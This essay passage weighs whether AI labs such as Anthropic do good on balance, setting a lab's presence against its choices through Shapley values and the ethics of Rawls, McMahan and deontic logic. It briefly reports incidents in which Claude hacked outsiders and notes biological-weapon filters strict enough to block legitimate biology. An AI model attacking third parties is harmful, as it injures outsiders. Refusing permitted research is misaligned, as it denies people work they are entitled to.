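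Anthropic and OpenAI have since put pressure on each other. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, a powerful update to Anthropic's coding tool led OpenAI to put more resources into its own. But a forum writer thought the 2024 release of Claude 3 was unlikely to make OpenAI release its next model sooner. The writer also thought that Anthropic's place at the frontier had improved OpenAI's safety commitments, but acknowledged that OpenAI might invest less in alignment if its lead shrank.

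Experimental evidence suggests that the pressure to take safety risks depends on who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which developing faster earned players more but could cause harm. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies may react differently because they have boards, lawyers and reputations. If they react the same way, a newcomer does the most harm by overtaking its rivals and much less by staying slightly behind them. Anthropic's shift from following the frontier to leading it would then matter more than its founding.

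Competition does not necessarily make firms move faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms can each change speed at any time, and finds that the threat of an all-out race later can persuade both to go slowly now, without government help. But such restraint is usually harder to maintain with three or four firms, because any one of them can break it.

People also disagree about what would happen without Anthropic. One argued that a race between two labs would be easier to end than a race between three, and that each lab would have more reason to invest in safety because it would be more likely to win. Another replied that rivals can also hold each other back, so removing one might let the other grow faster. A third judged the founding of Anthropic a good choice in retrospect and the founding of OpenAI a bad one. In their view, removing Anthropic would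 not calm the race because other companies would carry on, whereas Google's parent company has less commercial need to hurry. Each lab has to be compared with a different world without it, because OpenAI entered a field led by Google and Anthropic entered one that already included OpenAI.

### The people a new lab draws in

A new lab also changes what people do with their careers. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of people make Anthropic's models more capable because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, and would not do such work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, without Anthropic these people would be doing something else, and AI would be advancing at least slightly more slowly. The number is one critic's estimate, but Anthropic did recruit heavily among people who worry about catastrophe.

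Another critic thinks this makes Anthropic more harmful than OpenAI, because it gives worried people a respectable reason to take the money and keep quiet about the danger. The critic thinks OpenAI did the most harm in this way when Amodei and others known for their concern about safety worked there. So the complaint applies to any lab that attracts safety-minded people.

Defenders reply that these recruits also do useful work. One defender suggested that if only OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the frontier, labs might work less closely with the UK's AI Security Institute and do less research on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and AI safety would probably have much less money. This defender noted that other labs would have existed without Anthropic, but still called their own view of Anthropic's overall effect "uncertain".

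Some of the harm from recruitment may not belong in the presence effect. A lab with default conduct would also attract engineers, through pay and computing power. But Samin's dozens of engineers came because they thought Anthropic was different, and decisions such as holding back Claude helped create that belief. Part of the harm is therefore a side effect of good decisions, and an assessor could reasonably count it under the lab's choices. That would make the presence effect smaller and the choices look worse, but the total would stay the same.

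### The signal that building is acceptable

Some critics worry most about what a careful lab leads other people to believe. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees sincerely worry about AI but accuses the company of "tractability washing", by which he seems to mean making the problem look easier to solve than it is. In his view, Anthropic's work on AI gives everybody else an excuse to build it too. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though he would rather nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

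*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* describes a related effect on competitors. So few companies are trying to build AI as capable as people that one more makes the goal seem more "real", and other companies and countries then fear missing out. On this view, a public and credible withdrawal by Anthropic would probably calm the race, though much would depend on how it withdrew.

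The critic who guessed at 75 units of harm per dollar also thought there was a significant chance, though less than one half, that Anthropic was the worst lab, because its partial efforts on safety might reassure the public enough to prevent good regulation. If so, a good decision, such as a sensible delay, also does harm by giving the public another reason to trust the industry to manage itself.

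This effect was probably small when Anthropic began. By 2021, DeepMind had been working towards general AI for about a decade and OpenAI for five years, so one more company added little to the project's respectability. Anthropic's leaders have also warned the public about the dangers more insistently than most of their rivals. The effect is probably larger now, since a company worth around $2 trillion shows investors and governments that people who fear the technology can build it and prosper. But nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example has influenced decisions to build AI or governments' decisions not to regulate it.

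### Why decisions do not add up

Even someone who leaves presence aside cannot find the effect of a lab's choices by adding up its decisions one at a time. Suppose that a lab delays a release and also publishes a safety method. The delay alone would cut the risk by 0.3 points and publishing alone would cut it by 0.4. Together they cut it by only 0.5, because the method prevents some of the accidents that the extra time would also have prevented. How much credit each decision gets depends on which one we count first:

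| Order of counting | Credit for the delay | Credit for publishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay first | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Publishing first | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average of both orders | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Ignoring the overlap can reverse the existence verdict. Suppose that the lab's presence raised the risk by 0.6 points and its choices together cut it by 0.5. The world is then 0.1 points more dangerous with the lab. Someone who adds the choices' separate figures gets a cut of 0.7 and wrongly concludes that the world is 0.1 points safer.

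The average in the table is the Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of cooperation. Nuño Sempere recommends it in *Shapley values* (2019) for cases where several people contribute to one result. The contributors' shares always add up to the total, and no one gets extra credit for going first or last.

Gan runs into the same difficulty when asking why labs race. In the model, competition for the prize and each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others together raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6 to 75 per cent. Removing the competition before the neglect closes 91 per cent of that gap, but removing it afterwards closes only 39 per cent, and the average is 65 per cent. One critic could attribute nine-tenths of the increase to competition and another two-fifths, and both could be using Gan's model correctly.

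A weakness of averaging is that the answer depends on how finely we divide the participants or decisions. In one of Sempere's examples, a government vaccination programme and a charity that sends reminders together get an extra 500,000 people vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 if we treat the government as one participant, but about 45,000 if we treat it as ten necessary agencies. The same problem would arise with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, which we could count as one decision or several. Averages are also a poor guide to what to do next. A lab that has already published its method and is considering a delay should expect a benefit of 0.1 from delaying, not 0.2.

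The problem of sharing credit also applies to blame for the race. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release the language model GPT-2, doing 10 million units of damage in total. Each can truthfully say they made no difference, because the other nine would have done the damage anyway. Their individual effects therefore add up to zero, although together they caused all the damage. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units.

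Several AI labs could be in the same position. If the others would have replaced any one of them, each has a presence effect of about zero, and every one could receive a favourable existence verdict even if the industry created all the danger. The existence effect still measures the difference one lab made, but it is little help in judging that lab's share of responsibility for what they did together, or whether it was morally right to take part.

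### Does taking the lab as given flatter it?

Critics of Anthropic have a serious objection to judging decisions separately. Judging a decision means taking the lab's existence as given, so any harm the lab did by existing, which may be its largest, becomes part of the baseline and isn't counted. Someone who looks only at the careful newcomer's decisions sees that the company cut the risk by 0.7 points, but not that its presence added 1.5.

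Judging a lab by its individual decisions can also flatter it more when its existence does more harm. In Gan's model, the newcomer can earn 18 points of credit for almost stopping its research only because racing would have added 22. A small lab that posed no danger could not earn so much credit for restraint. Anthropic received praise for keeping Mythos from the public, and it could do so only because it had built something that dangerous.

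The objection is right about decision verdicts used alone, so both figures should be reported. If readers are told that a lab's choices cut the risk by 0.7 points and its presence raised it by 1.5, they can see that the total is a rise of 0.8. Reporting both also guards against the opposite mistake. Taking the lab as given makes the careless newcomer look harmful, although the world is safer because it exists. Judging decisions alone is therefore lenient only towards labs whose presence does harm, and Anthropic's supporters and opponents disagree about whether it is one of them.

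The objection is still right that somebody has to guess what default conduct would have been, and the delay of the first Claude shows how much can depend on that guess. If a typical company would have launched at once, Anthropic's choice postponed the race by three months. But OpenAI, the most obvious example of a typical rival, was also holding back a chatbot in 2022 and considering a launch the following March. If waiting was normal, Anthropic deserves no special credit for it, and the presence effect falls from six and a half months to three and a half. The existence effect is three and a half months either way, because a mistake about default conduct changes only how the total is divided between its two parts.

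A lab can also change the standard by which people judge it. If rivals copied Anthropic's safety policies, they behave better than they would have without it, so comparing Anthropic with them gives it too little credit. If competition from Anthropic made them rush, they behave worse, and Anthropic gets credit for being more careful than companies it helped make less careful. To avoid this, an assessor should ask how a typical company would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed, which is harder to find out than how OpenAI behaves today.

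Supporters who say that Anthropic is better than its rivals should say which rivals they mean and what they think those companies would have done without it. They should give a range for that conduct. If the risk would have been between 20.8 and 22.0 per cent had the careful newcomer followed default conduct, its choices deserve credit for lowering the risk by 0 to 1.2 points. Its presence, apart from those choices, added 0.8 to 2.0 points, so its existence raised the risk by 0.8 points on balance in every case. That 0.8 still depends on a guess about the risk in a world without the lab, which nobody can observe either.

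## Whether an act can be right inside an enterprise that should not exist

Separating the effect of a lab's existence from the effects of its choices shows how a harmful company can make a good decision. Some people may object that if nobody should be building this technology, it makes little sense to praise a company for building it well. Philosophers have long argued about this problem, mostly in connection with punishment, war and murder, and each of their arguments applies only partly to AI.

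### Rawls on practices and the acts within them

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls defended utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Critics had objected that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if the hanging deterred enough crime. Rawls replied that they had confused justifying a practice with justifying an act that falls under it. By a practice he meant an activity whose rules set up roles, moves and penalties, such as a game, a trial or a parliament.

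John Rawls's "Two Concepts of Rules" describes a son asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father gives a different kind of answer, such as that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge considers what J did, while a legislator considers what prisons will do for society. The judge may not jail J just because it would do some good, even though doing good is the reason for having prisons.

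Whether a lab should exist is like a question for a legislator, while whether it acted well on a given day is more like a question for a judge. Someone who thinks the lab should not exist can still think it acted well that day, just as someone who wants to abolish prisons can still say that a judge convicted the right man.

Rawls answered the objection about the innocent man by asking who would have the power to hang him. He imagined an institution called "telishment", in which officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think it would benefit society. Under telishment, nobody could tell whether a convicted man was guilty, everyone would fear being next, and it is hard to see what would keep the officials in check. Hanging the man looks useful only if we ignore these effects of the institution that would allow it.

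The same test applies to a lab. Suppose its leaders quietly skip a safety test because they think the model is harmless and a rival is about to launch. They may be right this time. But Rawls's approach is to assess a lab whose leaders are allowed to skip any safety test whenever they think it best, and such a lab is much harder to defend. Anyone who argues that the lab should exist has to defend it with that power included.

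### Is a safety policy a promise or a rule of thumb?

Rawls's other example is the practice of promising. He argued that the point of a promise is to give up the right to decide each case on its merits, so that other people can make plans. Someone who breaks a promise and explains only that it seemed best on the whole has not understood what a promise is. Rawls compares him to a batter who asks for four strikes instead of three because four would be best this time. The batter may argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but then he is speaking as a reformer rather than a player. Rawls does allow a promise-breaker to plead that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.

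He contrasts these rules with rules of thumb, which record what has usually worked and which anyone may set aside when a case looks unusual.

A lab is not a practice in Rawls's sense. Nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball, but training a model, publishing a method and lobbying for a bill are the same acts whoever does them. So a chief executive can't answer a critic by saying that this is what running a lab involves, the way a judge can by pointing to the law.

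A published safety policy such as Anthropic's RSP comes closer. Some acts are possible only because the policy exists, such as declaring that a model has reached one of the policy's thresholds. The policy also lets governments, employees and rivals know what to expect. If it works like a promise, Anthropic can't justify departing from it by saying that doing so seemed best on the whole. If it is a rule of thumb, Anthropic may depart from it freely, but then it doesn't reassure anyone.

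A lab may be tempted to call its policy binding but treat it as a rule of thumb, which would give it a reason to hide the exceptions. Allan (2020), in *John Rawls*, values Rawls's argument largely because it removes the need for this kind of duplicity. He recalls the example of a Frenchman in wartime England who uses more than his ration of gas and electricity. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accepted that the man should do this if he could keep it secret, but that others should condemn and punish him if they found out.

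Anthropic also writes its own policy and can change it. When it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, it acted, in Rawls's terms, as a reformer rather than as a player breaking a rule. In a footnote, Rawls discusses a son who promises his dying father to handle the estate in a certain way, then considers the promise as if he were entitled to change the practice of promising. Rawls leaves open whether the son has any right to switch roles. He thinks the son would still find good reasons to leave the practice alone, because if such promises could be set aside, nobody could ask for or give them. A lab that can amend its policy whenever the policy becomes burdensome has the same difficulty. The RSP is one of the borderline cases Rawls expected, and it would be much more like a practice if Anthropic needed an outside body's consent to weaken a commitment.

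The comparison has a more serious limit, because Rawls thought punishment and promising were institutions worth having. He never defends a judge who correctly applies the rules of telishment, and he says that citing a practice's rules is no help when someone doubts the practice itself. So he shows that judging an institution is different from judging an act within it, but not that an act can be right inside an institution that should not exist. War is a better test, because at least one side usually should not be fighting.

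### Walzer and McMahan on fighting an unjust war

Traditional just war theory has one set of rules for going to war and another for how soldiers fight. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer called the two "logically independent", since an army can fight a just war cruelly or an unjust war by the rules. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) summarizes Walzer's view that soldiers fight permissibly, whatever their side's aims, if they attack only other soldiers and keep unintended harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. If the same were true of AI, an engineer who followed the safety rules would do nothing wrong by working for a company that should not exist.

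The best-known reply is McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004). It starts from Walzer's example of a thief who shoots a bank guard reaching for a gun. Walzer accepted that the thief can't plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer thought soldiers were different because governments conscript them, deceive them and appeal to their sense of duty. McMahan answers that these facts may excuse a soldier from blame but do not make his acts permissible.

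The excuses are weaker still for people who work at labs. Nobody conscripts engineers, and they can resign, as Zarkesh did. Many of them sincerely believe that their company makes the world safer, and on some views an act is permissible if the person reasonably believes facts that would justify it. McMahan thinks only a minority of soldiers in unjust wars would meet this standard, because people who are about to kill must take great care to find out whether their cause is just. He adds that wars are rarely just on both sides and sometimes unjust on both, so most soldiers in history have probably fought for a bad cause. Several labs claim that powerful AI would be safest in their hands. At most one of them can be right, so each lab's employees have good reason to check their own lab's claim.

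Walzer also argued that war has rules and robbery has none, so taking part in a war can't be wrong in itself. McMahan replies that rules can limit a wrong without making it permissible. He cites a story the philosopher Derek Parfit told about his mother, whose boat was held up by bandits on a Chinese river in the 1930s. The bandits' principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to lose her engagement ring or her wedding ring. The rule left her better off, but they still robbed her. Similarly, people who think that no company should build frontier AI can be glad that a lab has a responsible scaling policy and still think the lab is wrong to build it. McMahan suggests that society has no recognised rules of robbery partly because they would make theft seem more acceptable. Some of Anthropic's critics similarly worry that careful labs make building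 frontier AI seem more acceptable.

### "This keeps us ahead"

McMahan's central argument concerns proportionality, the rule that an attack's harm must not be excessive compared with the good it achieves. Military writers usually measure that good by how much the attack contributes to victory. McMahan objects that nobody can weigh deaths against a contribution to victory without asking whether the victory would be good. A Nazi soldier could not justify killing by how much it helped the Nazis win. McMahan argues in a later article, *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), that an aggressor may benefit from achieving its wrongful ends, but the benefit cannot offset the harm to its victims.

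A lab that defends a risky release by saying "this keeps us ahead" is arguing like a general who defends an attack by saying it will help to win the war. The defence depends on the assumption that the lab should exist. If it should not, something else has to justify the risk. Staying ahead may even count against the release, just as McMahan thinks that victory in an unjust war would presumably have negative value.

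Some good acts keep their value even when the cause is bad. In McMahan's clearest example, soldiers on the just side are about to attack innocent civilians to force a surrender. Soldiers fighting for the aggressor may use force to stop them, because saving the civilians is good whatever cause the rescuers are fighting for. Similarly, a safety method that other labs can use keeps its value whoever invented it.

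McMahan adds that if the aggressor's soldiers could save the civilians by ending their own unjust war in time, they should do that instead. This condition bears on Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their software. An opponent of Anthropic could say that it should have locked Mythos away or deleted it if no other model could find the flaws. But if rivals were close to building similar models, deleting Mythos would not have protected anyone for long, and even an opponent has reason to approve of the repairs.

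Work that helps both safety and the company is harder to judge. McMahan considers a medic who heals a soldier so that he can return to fighting an unjust war. He thinks the medic acts permissibly, even if the medic wants the soldier to return to battle, because healing him is too remote from the fighting to be an act of war. The medic may still share some responsibility for what the soldier does next. A safety researcher whose work also makes a chatbot easier to sell, as Constitutional AI did, is in a somewhat similar position, but is closer to the harm because the method becomes part of the product. Someone who spends all day tuning the commercial model is more like a munitions worker than a medic.

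McMahan also discusses a soldier who deliberately misleads his own forces into attacking less important targets. He counts him as fighting for the other side, and thinks it may be better for the soldier to stay than to refuse to fight, because a more effective soldier would replace him. This supports Carlsmith's view that some people are right to work at institutions they consider harmful. The example applies to a researcher who publishes results that embarrass the company, but not to someone who does the company's ordinary work while privately disapproving of it.

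### Obedience, rights and laws

McMahan thinks the strongest argument for letting soldiers fight in an unjust war is that valuable institutions need people to carry out decisions they disagree with. Courts could not function if each police officer enforced only the laws he liked. McMahan accepts that this sometimes makes it right to do what would otherwise be wrong. But the institution must be just and important, and some acts are too serious to justify this way, such as executing a man the officials know is innocent. He thinks killing people who are defending themselves against aggression is also too serious.

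A company has a weaker claim to obedience than a democratic state, but the argument for obedience still has some force within a lab, and it can support caution. A lab where each engineer followed only the safety rules he agreed with would be more dangerous than one where everyone followed all of them. Even people who want the lab to close should want its staff to obey a rule against unsafe testing that the staff find silly.

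The comparison with war is weakest where McMahan relies on rights. A soldier kills particular people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, while a lab imposes some chance of disaster on everyone and sells most people something they want. McMahan holds that no amount of economic growth could justify a war. Someone who judges labs only by expected harm and benefit can count new medicines in favour of even a bad lab, but someone who thinks no company may risk other people's lives without their consent will be closer to McMahan's view.

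McMahan argues that the laws of war must treat both sides alike, even though his moral theory does not, because nearly all soldiers believe their cause is just. If winners could punish ordinary soldiers for taking part, they would declare their own war just and take revenge, and losing armies would have a reason to keep fighting. AI law needs the same neutrality. A law that exempted safety-minded companies would be useless, because every lab would claim to be one. Legislators can therefore write rules for all labs without deciding which of them should exist.

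McMahan adds that a convention of this kind may stop binding one side when the other breaks it. Similar reasoning underlies OpenAI's rule that it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without them. The weakness in both cases is that each side decides for itself whether the other has broken the convention.

### Gentle murder

Walzer and McMahan disagree about whether someone can act rightly in a bad cause. A related question is what to tell people who are not going to do what they should. In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester showed that a simple answer to it leads to a contradiction. Robinson (1986) sets out the two rules that he started from. Smith is obliged not to murder Jones, and Smith is obliged, if he murders Jones, to do it gently. Both seem reasonable. Now suppose that Smith does murder Jones:

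1. Since Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder Jones gently.
2. Anyone who murders gently commits murder.
3. Someone who ought to do a thing ought to do whatever it logically involves.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

According to Joaquin's *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Joaquin thinks the paradox is ill-formulated.

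One way to block the argument is to read the rule about gentleness as a single duty either not to murder or to murder gently. Smith's crime then doesn't create a duty to murder gently, which the argument needs. But this reading doesn't explain why a gentle murder is better than a brutal one. By the same logic, Smith has a duty either not to murder or to murder brutally, since not murdering satisfies that too.

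A better solution ranks Smith's options, with refraining first, gentle murder second and brutal murder last. He ought to take the highest option, which is to refrain. If he is not going to refrain, he ought to take the next highest, which is to murder gently. Logicians write this as O(gentle | murder), which means that gentleness is obligatory given a murder. Smith doesn't acquire an unconditional duty to murder gently when he commits the murder, because he could have refrained. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) treats the example in much the same way.

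Someone who opposes frontier labs can prefer having no lab to having a careful one, and a careful lab to a careless one. She can then say "if you start a lab, make it a careful one" without advising anyone to start one. A founder who reasoned "I am going to start a lab, any lab I start ought to be careful, so I ought to start a careful lab" would be making the mistake in Forrester's paradox. Anthropic's founding premise avoids this mistake because it ranks a careful lab above no lab, a ranking that opponents reject.

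The leaders of an AI lab can't undo its founding, but they can still close it. Judgements of the lab's individual decisions are conditional on its staying open. A critic might say, for example, that if the lab isn't going to close, it ought to delay its next model. An outsider is entitled to reason this way because she can't close the lab. Its leaders can, so they shouldn't take its staying open as given and conclude that nobody can ask more of them than a delay. They need an argument that closing would be worse.

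### Professor Procrastinate

The founders of a lab also have to consider whether they will keep their word. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) raised this problem in *Oughts, options, and actualism* by asking whether Professor Procrastinate should accept an invitation to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. If he declines, a slightly less suitable person will write it. It would be worst if he accepted and never wrote it, and he knows that this is what would happen, because he would keep putting it off even though he could write it.

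Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether what people would freely do affects what they are obliged to do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* explains. Actualists say that it does, so Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists say that he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review.

If Procrastinate follows the possibilists' advice and accepts, the review never appears. But the actualists seem to let him escape a duty by being lazy, when a more conscientious colleague would have to accept. One could also think that friends should advise him to decline, but that he is still obliged to accept and do the work.

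Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, and they believed that no ethical theory should make it impossible to do everything one ought. But on their view Procrastinate ought to decline the review and also ought to accept and write it, and he can't do both. Their answer, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review. If he did accept and write it, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought.

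Invented numbers show what the problem means for the founders of a lab:

| What the founders do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stay out | 20.0% |
| Found the lab and keep their promises | 19.0% |
| Found the lab and end up behaving like a typical rival | 21.5% |

A possibilist says the founders should start the lab and keep their promises. An actualist first asks how likely they are to keep them. If that probability is p, starting the lab leads to an expected risk of 21.5 − 2.5p per cent, which is below 20 per cent only when p is greater than 0.6. Founders who think they have an even chance of keeping their promises would expect a risk of 20.25 per cent, so on the actualist view they should not start the lab, even though they could start it and keep their promises.

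Whether Procrastinate writes the review depends only on him, but whether a lab keeps its promises also depends on investors, later directors and competitors. Possibilists and actualists both treat other people's behaviour as a fact to plan around, so they should agree that the founders needed to forecast the pressure they would face. They disagree only about whether the founders should also have allowed for their own weakness.

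The founders may also have had more options than the table shows. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter distinguish evaluating options from choosing which options to evaluate, and they think that choice depends on the question being asked. Procrastinate could accept and ask a strict colleague to collect the review on a fixed date. Founders can give outsiders the power to enforce their promises, which is roughly what Anthropic's trust was for. If this raised the chance of keeping the promises from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected risk would fall from 20.25 to 19.75 per cent, and founding the lab would become the safer choice.

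A running lab is like Professor Procrastinate after he has agreed to write the review. Even if he should have declined, he ought now to write it. If he realises he won't, he should send the book back while someone else still has time to review it. Similarly, a lab that expects to compromise on safety when it becomes expensive should leave the frontier, or at least warn governments, before then.

Each new model also gives a lab's leaders a choice like the one Procrastinate faced when he was invited to write the review. Before a training run, they should ask whether they would keep a dangerous model private if a rival were about to launch. If they know they would release it, an actualist would tell them not to train it, even though training it and keeping it private might be best. Assuming that they can always decide later not to release it is much like Procrastinate's belief that he can write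 the review next week.

### All or nothing

Joe Horton published another puzzle about falling short in 2017. In Pummer's version, two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. It seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. Horton also thought it obvious that people ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. Together, these claims imply that someone willing to save only one child ought to save neither, which is absurd.

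Horton's solution is that people who are willing to lose their arms can't use that loss as a reason not to save the second child. They ought to save both, or failing that, one. Pummer objects that this asks less of a selfish person than of a generous one. Horton recognised that the solution also implies that nobody who sacrifices something for others ever does more than duty requires.

Pummer instead rejects the principle that seemed obvious. He imagines two buttons, either of which will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. One saves a hundred children, and the other saves the same hundred and another child's foot. It is wrong to press the first button, since pressing the second requires no greater sacrifice. But it would be ridiculous to tell people who won't save the foot that they must let the hundred die. Pummer concludes that you ought to do the most good or none, but if you are not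 going to do the most good, you may do the next best thing or nothing. Edward, in *Farewell to arms*, also challenges a principle that Horton considered beyond dispute.

Some criticism of Anthropic can rely on the reasoning that Pummer rejects. A critic might argue that nobody did wrong by staying out of AI in 2021, and that it was wrong to found a lab that falls short of its ideals, so founders who were going to fall short should have stayed out. This doesn't follow, because if the lab does some good, its founders may have acted wrongly by achieving less than they could have at no greater sacrifice, and still have done better than if they had stayed out.

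Pummer's defence doesn't help the founders if the lab makes the world more dangerous, because in his examples the lesser good is still much better than doing nothing. Someone who thinks that Anthropic increases the risk overall will see its founding as a case of gentle murder, in which a careful lab is the second-worst option and staying out is the best. Whether the founders' situation resembles Pummer's examples or gentle murder therefore depends on whether the lab should exist, so the comparison can't settle that question.

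For a lab that is already running, the puzzle applies best to how it uses a sacrifice. When Anthropic postponed its training run to January, it gave up six weeks. If it used that time only for security, when it could also have improved its training data with no further sacrifice, it would have done wrong. That would not mean Anthropic should have started on time. On Horton's view, a lab willing to delay is obliged to do more than a rival that never considered it, but a better reason to expect more of Anthropic is that it promised more.

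The puzzle also favors labs too much, because the person who may keep his arms is a bystander who did not put the children in danger. People who have not yet founded a lab have the same permission to do nothing. A lab helps to create the danger, so it can't claim that permission, just as a driver can't refuse to brake because braking is burdensome.

### Where the arguments agree and divide

None of these philosophers thinks good conduct shows that an enterprise is good. Rawls's judge can convict the right man under a bad penal system, and Smith's gentleness does nothing to justify the murder. Even McMahan, the least forgiving of them, wants soldiers in an unjust war to show restraint. Opponents of frontier AI can therefore praise a lab's decision, or demand a better one, without contradicting themselves.

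Philosophers disagree about whether people inside an enterprise may ignore doubts about it. For Rawls, a judge can leave the question of whether prisons are worth having to the legislator, and for Walzer, a soldier can leave the question of whether a war is just to his government. McMahan thinks a bad cause takes away some of the soldier's reasons for acting. On the conditional view, stopping is always a better option for the leaders of a bad enterprise.

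McMahan's account and the conditional view fit labs better, because no legislator above a company's leaders has decided that the company should exist. The leaders decide both whether it should exist and how it acts, so they can't pass the harder question to someone else. McMahan's account helps to decide which of a lab's reasons should count, and the conditional view explains what it means to praise a lab's decision. Someone who thinks Anthropic should not exist can say that it was right to publish a method that made other companies' models safer, and wrong to take a risk only to stay ahead. She can also say that it was right to postpone its training run, given that it was not going to close. A supporter could accept her view of the method and the postponement without that condition, but would want to know how large the risk was and how much of a lead Anthropic gained by taking it.

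## Errors that follow when the two verdicts are merged

People rarely keep the two verdicts separate during an argument. In October 2026, soon after the leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Dario Amodei argued in public about the company's record. They partly talked past each other, but bad faith doesn't explain this, because both were civil and specific.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

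Calvin listed nine things from the past year that troubled him and asked, in effect, what sort of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz reprinted the list and summarised Amodei's answers to it.

| | Calvin's item | Amodei's answer | Mainly a dispute about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, begun before his call for a slowdown | Existence |
| 2 | Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same | Existence |
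| 3 | Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | The same | Existence |
| 4 | Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same | Existence |
| 5 | A new RSP without the promise to slow or stop alone | The company needs flexibility | Both |
| 6 | A weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside the RSP, with no binding rules on models used inside the company | The same | Both |
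| 7 | A letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, blaming a faulty set-up for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders | Anthropic could have handled it better | A decision |
| 8 | The remark "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House accord on superintelligence | The same | A decision |
| 9 | The draft federal bill | The same | A decision |

Amodei replied with his own list of things Anthropic had done in the same year that cost it money and, he argued, made people safer. The list included SB 53, the Mythos delay, his essay asking for governments to be able to block models, and filters against biological weapons that are so strict they also stop a good deal of legitimate biology. He wrote that biologists joke about the filters and competitors advertise looser rules, but that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for weapons.

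He also pointed out that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries, and supports limits on chip exports to China, although this annoys partners it depends on. He mentioned a clash with the US government in February without describing it. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the White House had demanded that Anthropic drop some of its restrictions on military use of its models, and the two were still in a legal dispute in November.

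Amodei believed that these things "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that they had substantial downsides, though he thinks other considerations left the company no choice in several cases.

### Sorting the nine items

If Anthropic had designed no chips, signed no large deals for computing power and kept Claude out of its research, it would probably have fallen behind the other leading labs quite soon. Someone who objects to all of the first four items is therefore objecting to Anthropic's place at the frontier. Any typical rival would do these things, and Google has designed its own AI chips for years, so they belong to the presence effect rather than to Anthropic's distinctive choices. Amodei made a similar point when he wrote that many of Calvin's complaints concern consequences of the race to the top, a strategy he thinks works far better from the frontier.

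More facts about chips would not make the two men agree on these items. Mowshowitz's explanation is that people's opinion of Anthropic depends on how hard they think AI safety is. If it is difficult but a well-run company can solve it with careful work, Anthropic looks very good. If it is much harder than that, things look grim whoever runs the labs.

Items 3 and 4 still include a decision about how much of its research Anthropic automates and how fast. Amodei later proposed that labs wait before using a new model in this way, which implies that a lab can limit this automation and stay at the frontier. A critic who asked Anthropic to adopt the wait now, on its own, would be disputing a decision. Replying that the work began before September addresses only a charge of hypocrisy and doesn't show that the work was a good idea.

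The last three items are different because Anthropic could have acted otherwise without giving up its position. It could have told Congress that it did not yet know why Claude had attacked outsiders. It later walked the letter back, so it seems to have reached a similar view. Someone who thinks Anthropic is good for the world has as much reason to dislike the letter as someone who wants the company closed, and perhaps more, since part of the case for Anthropic is that officials can believe what it tells them.

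Amodei's remark about second place involves both verdicts. Making it just after signing a voluntary accord with rivals was a decision, and he agreed that it could have gone better. But the remark itself is about whether Anthropic should exist, since it implies that the company has to lead. A month later he softened that claim, conceding that a race to the top could work from second place or joint first.

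Items 5 and 6 both mix points that depend on whether the company should exist with points that don't. Anthropic could have included binding rules for its internal use of models in the new framework, and one can criticise the omission without any view on whether the company should exist. But the defence "we need flexibility because rivals will not stop" does depend on that question.

Amodei could concede the last three items without giving up much, because a good company might make those mistakes. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei seems to think that the right number of mistakes is not zero. But he could not have conceded the first four without giving up his reason for having the company. Arguing through such a list point by point will make progress on letters and bills, which probably matter less for catastrophic risk than half a trillion dollars of computing power.

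### An overall impression that colours one act

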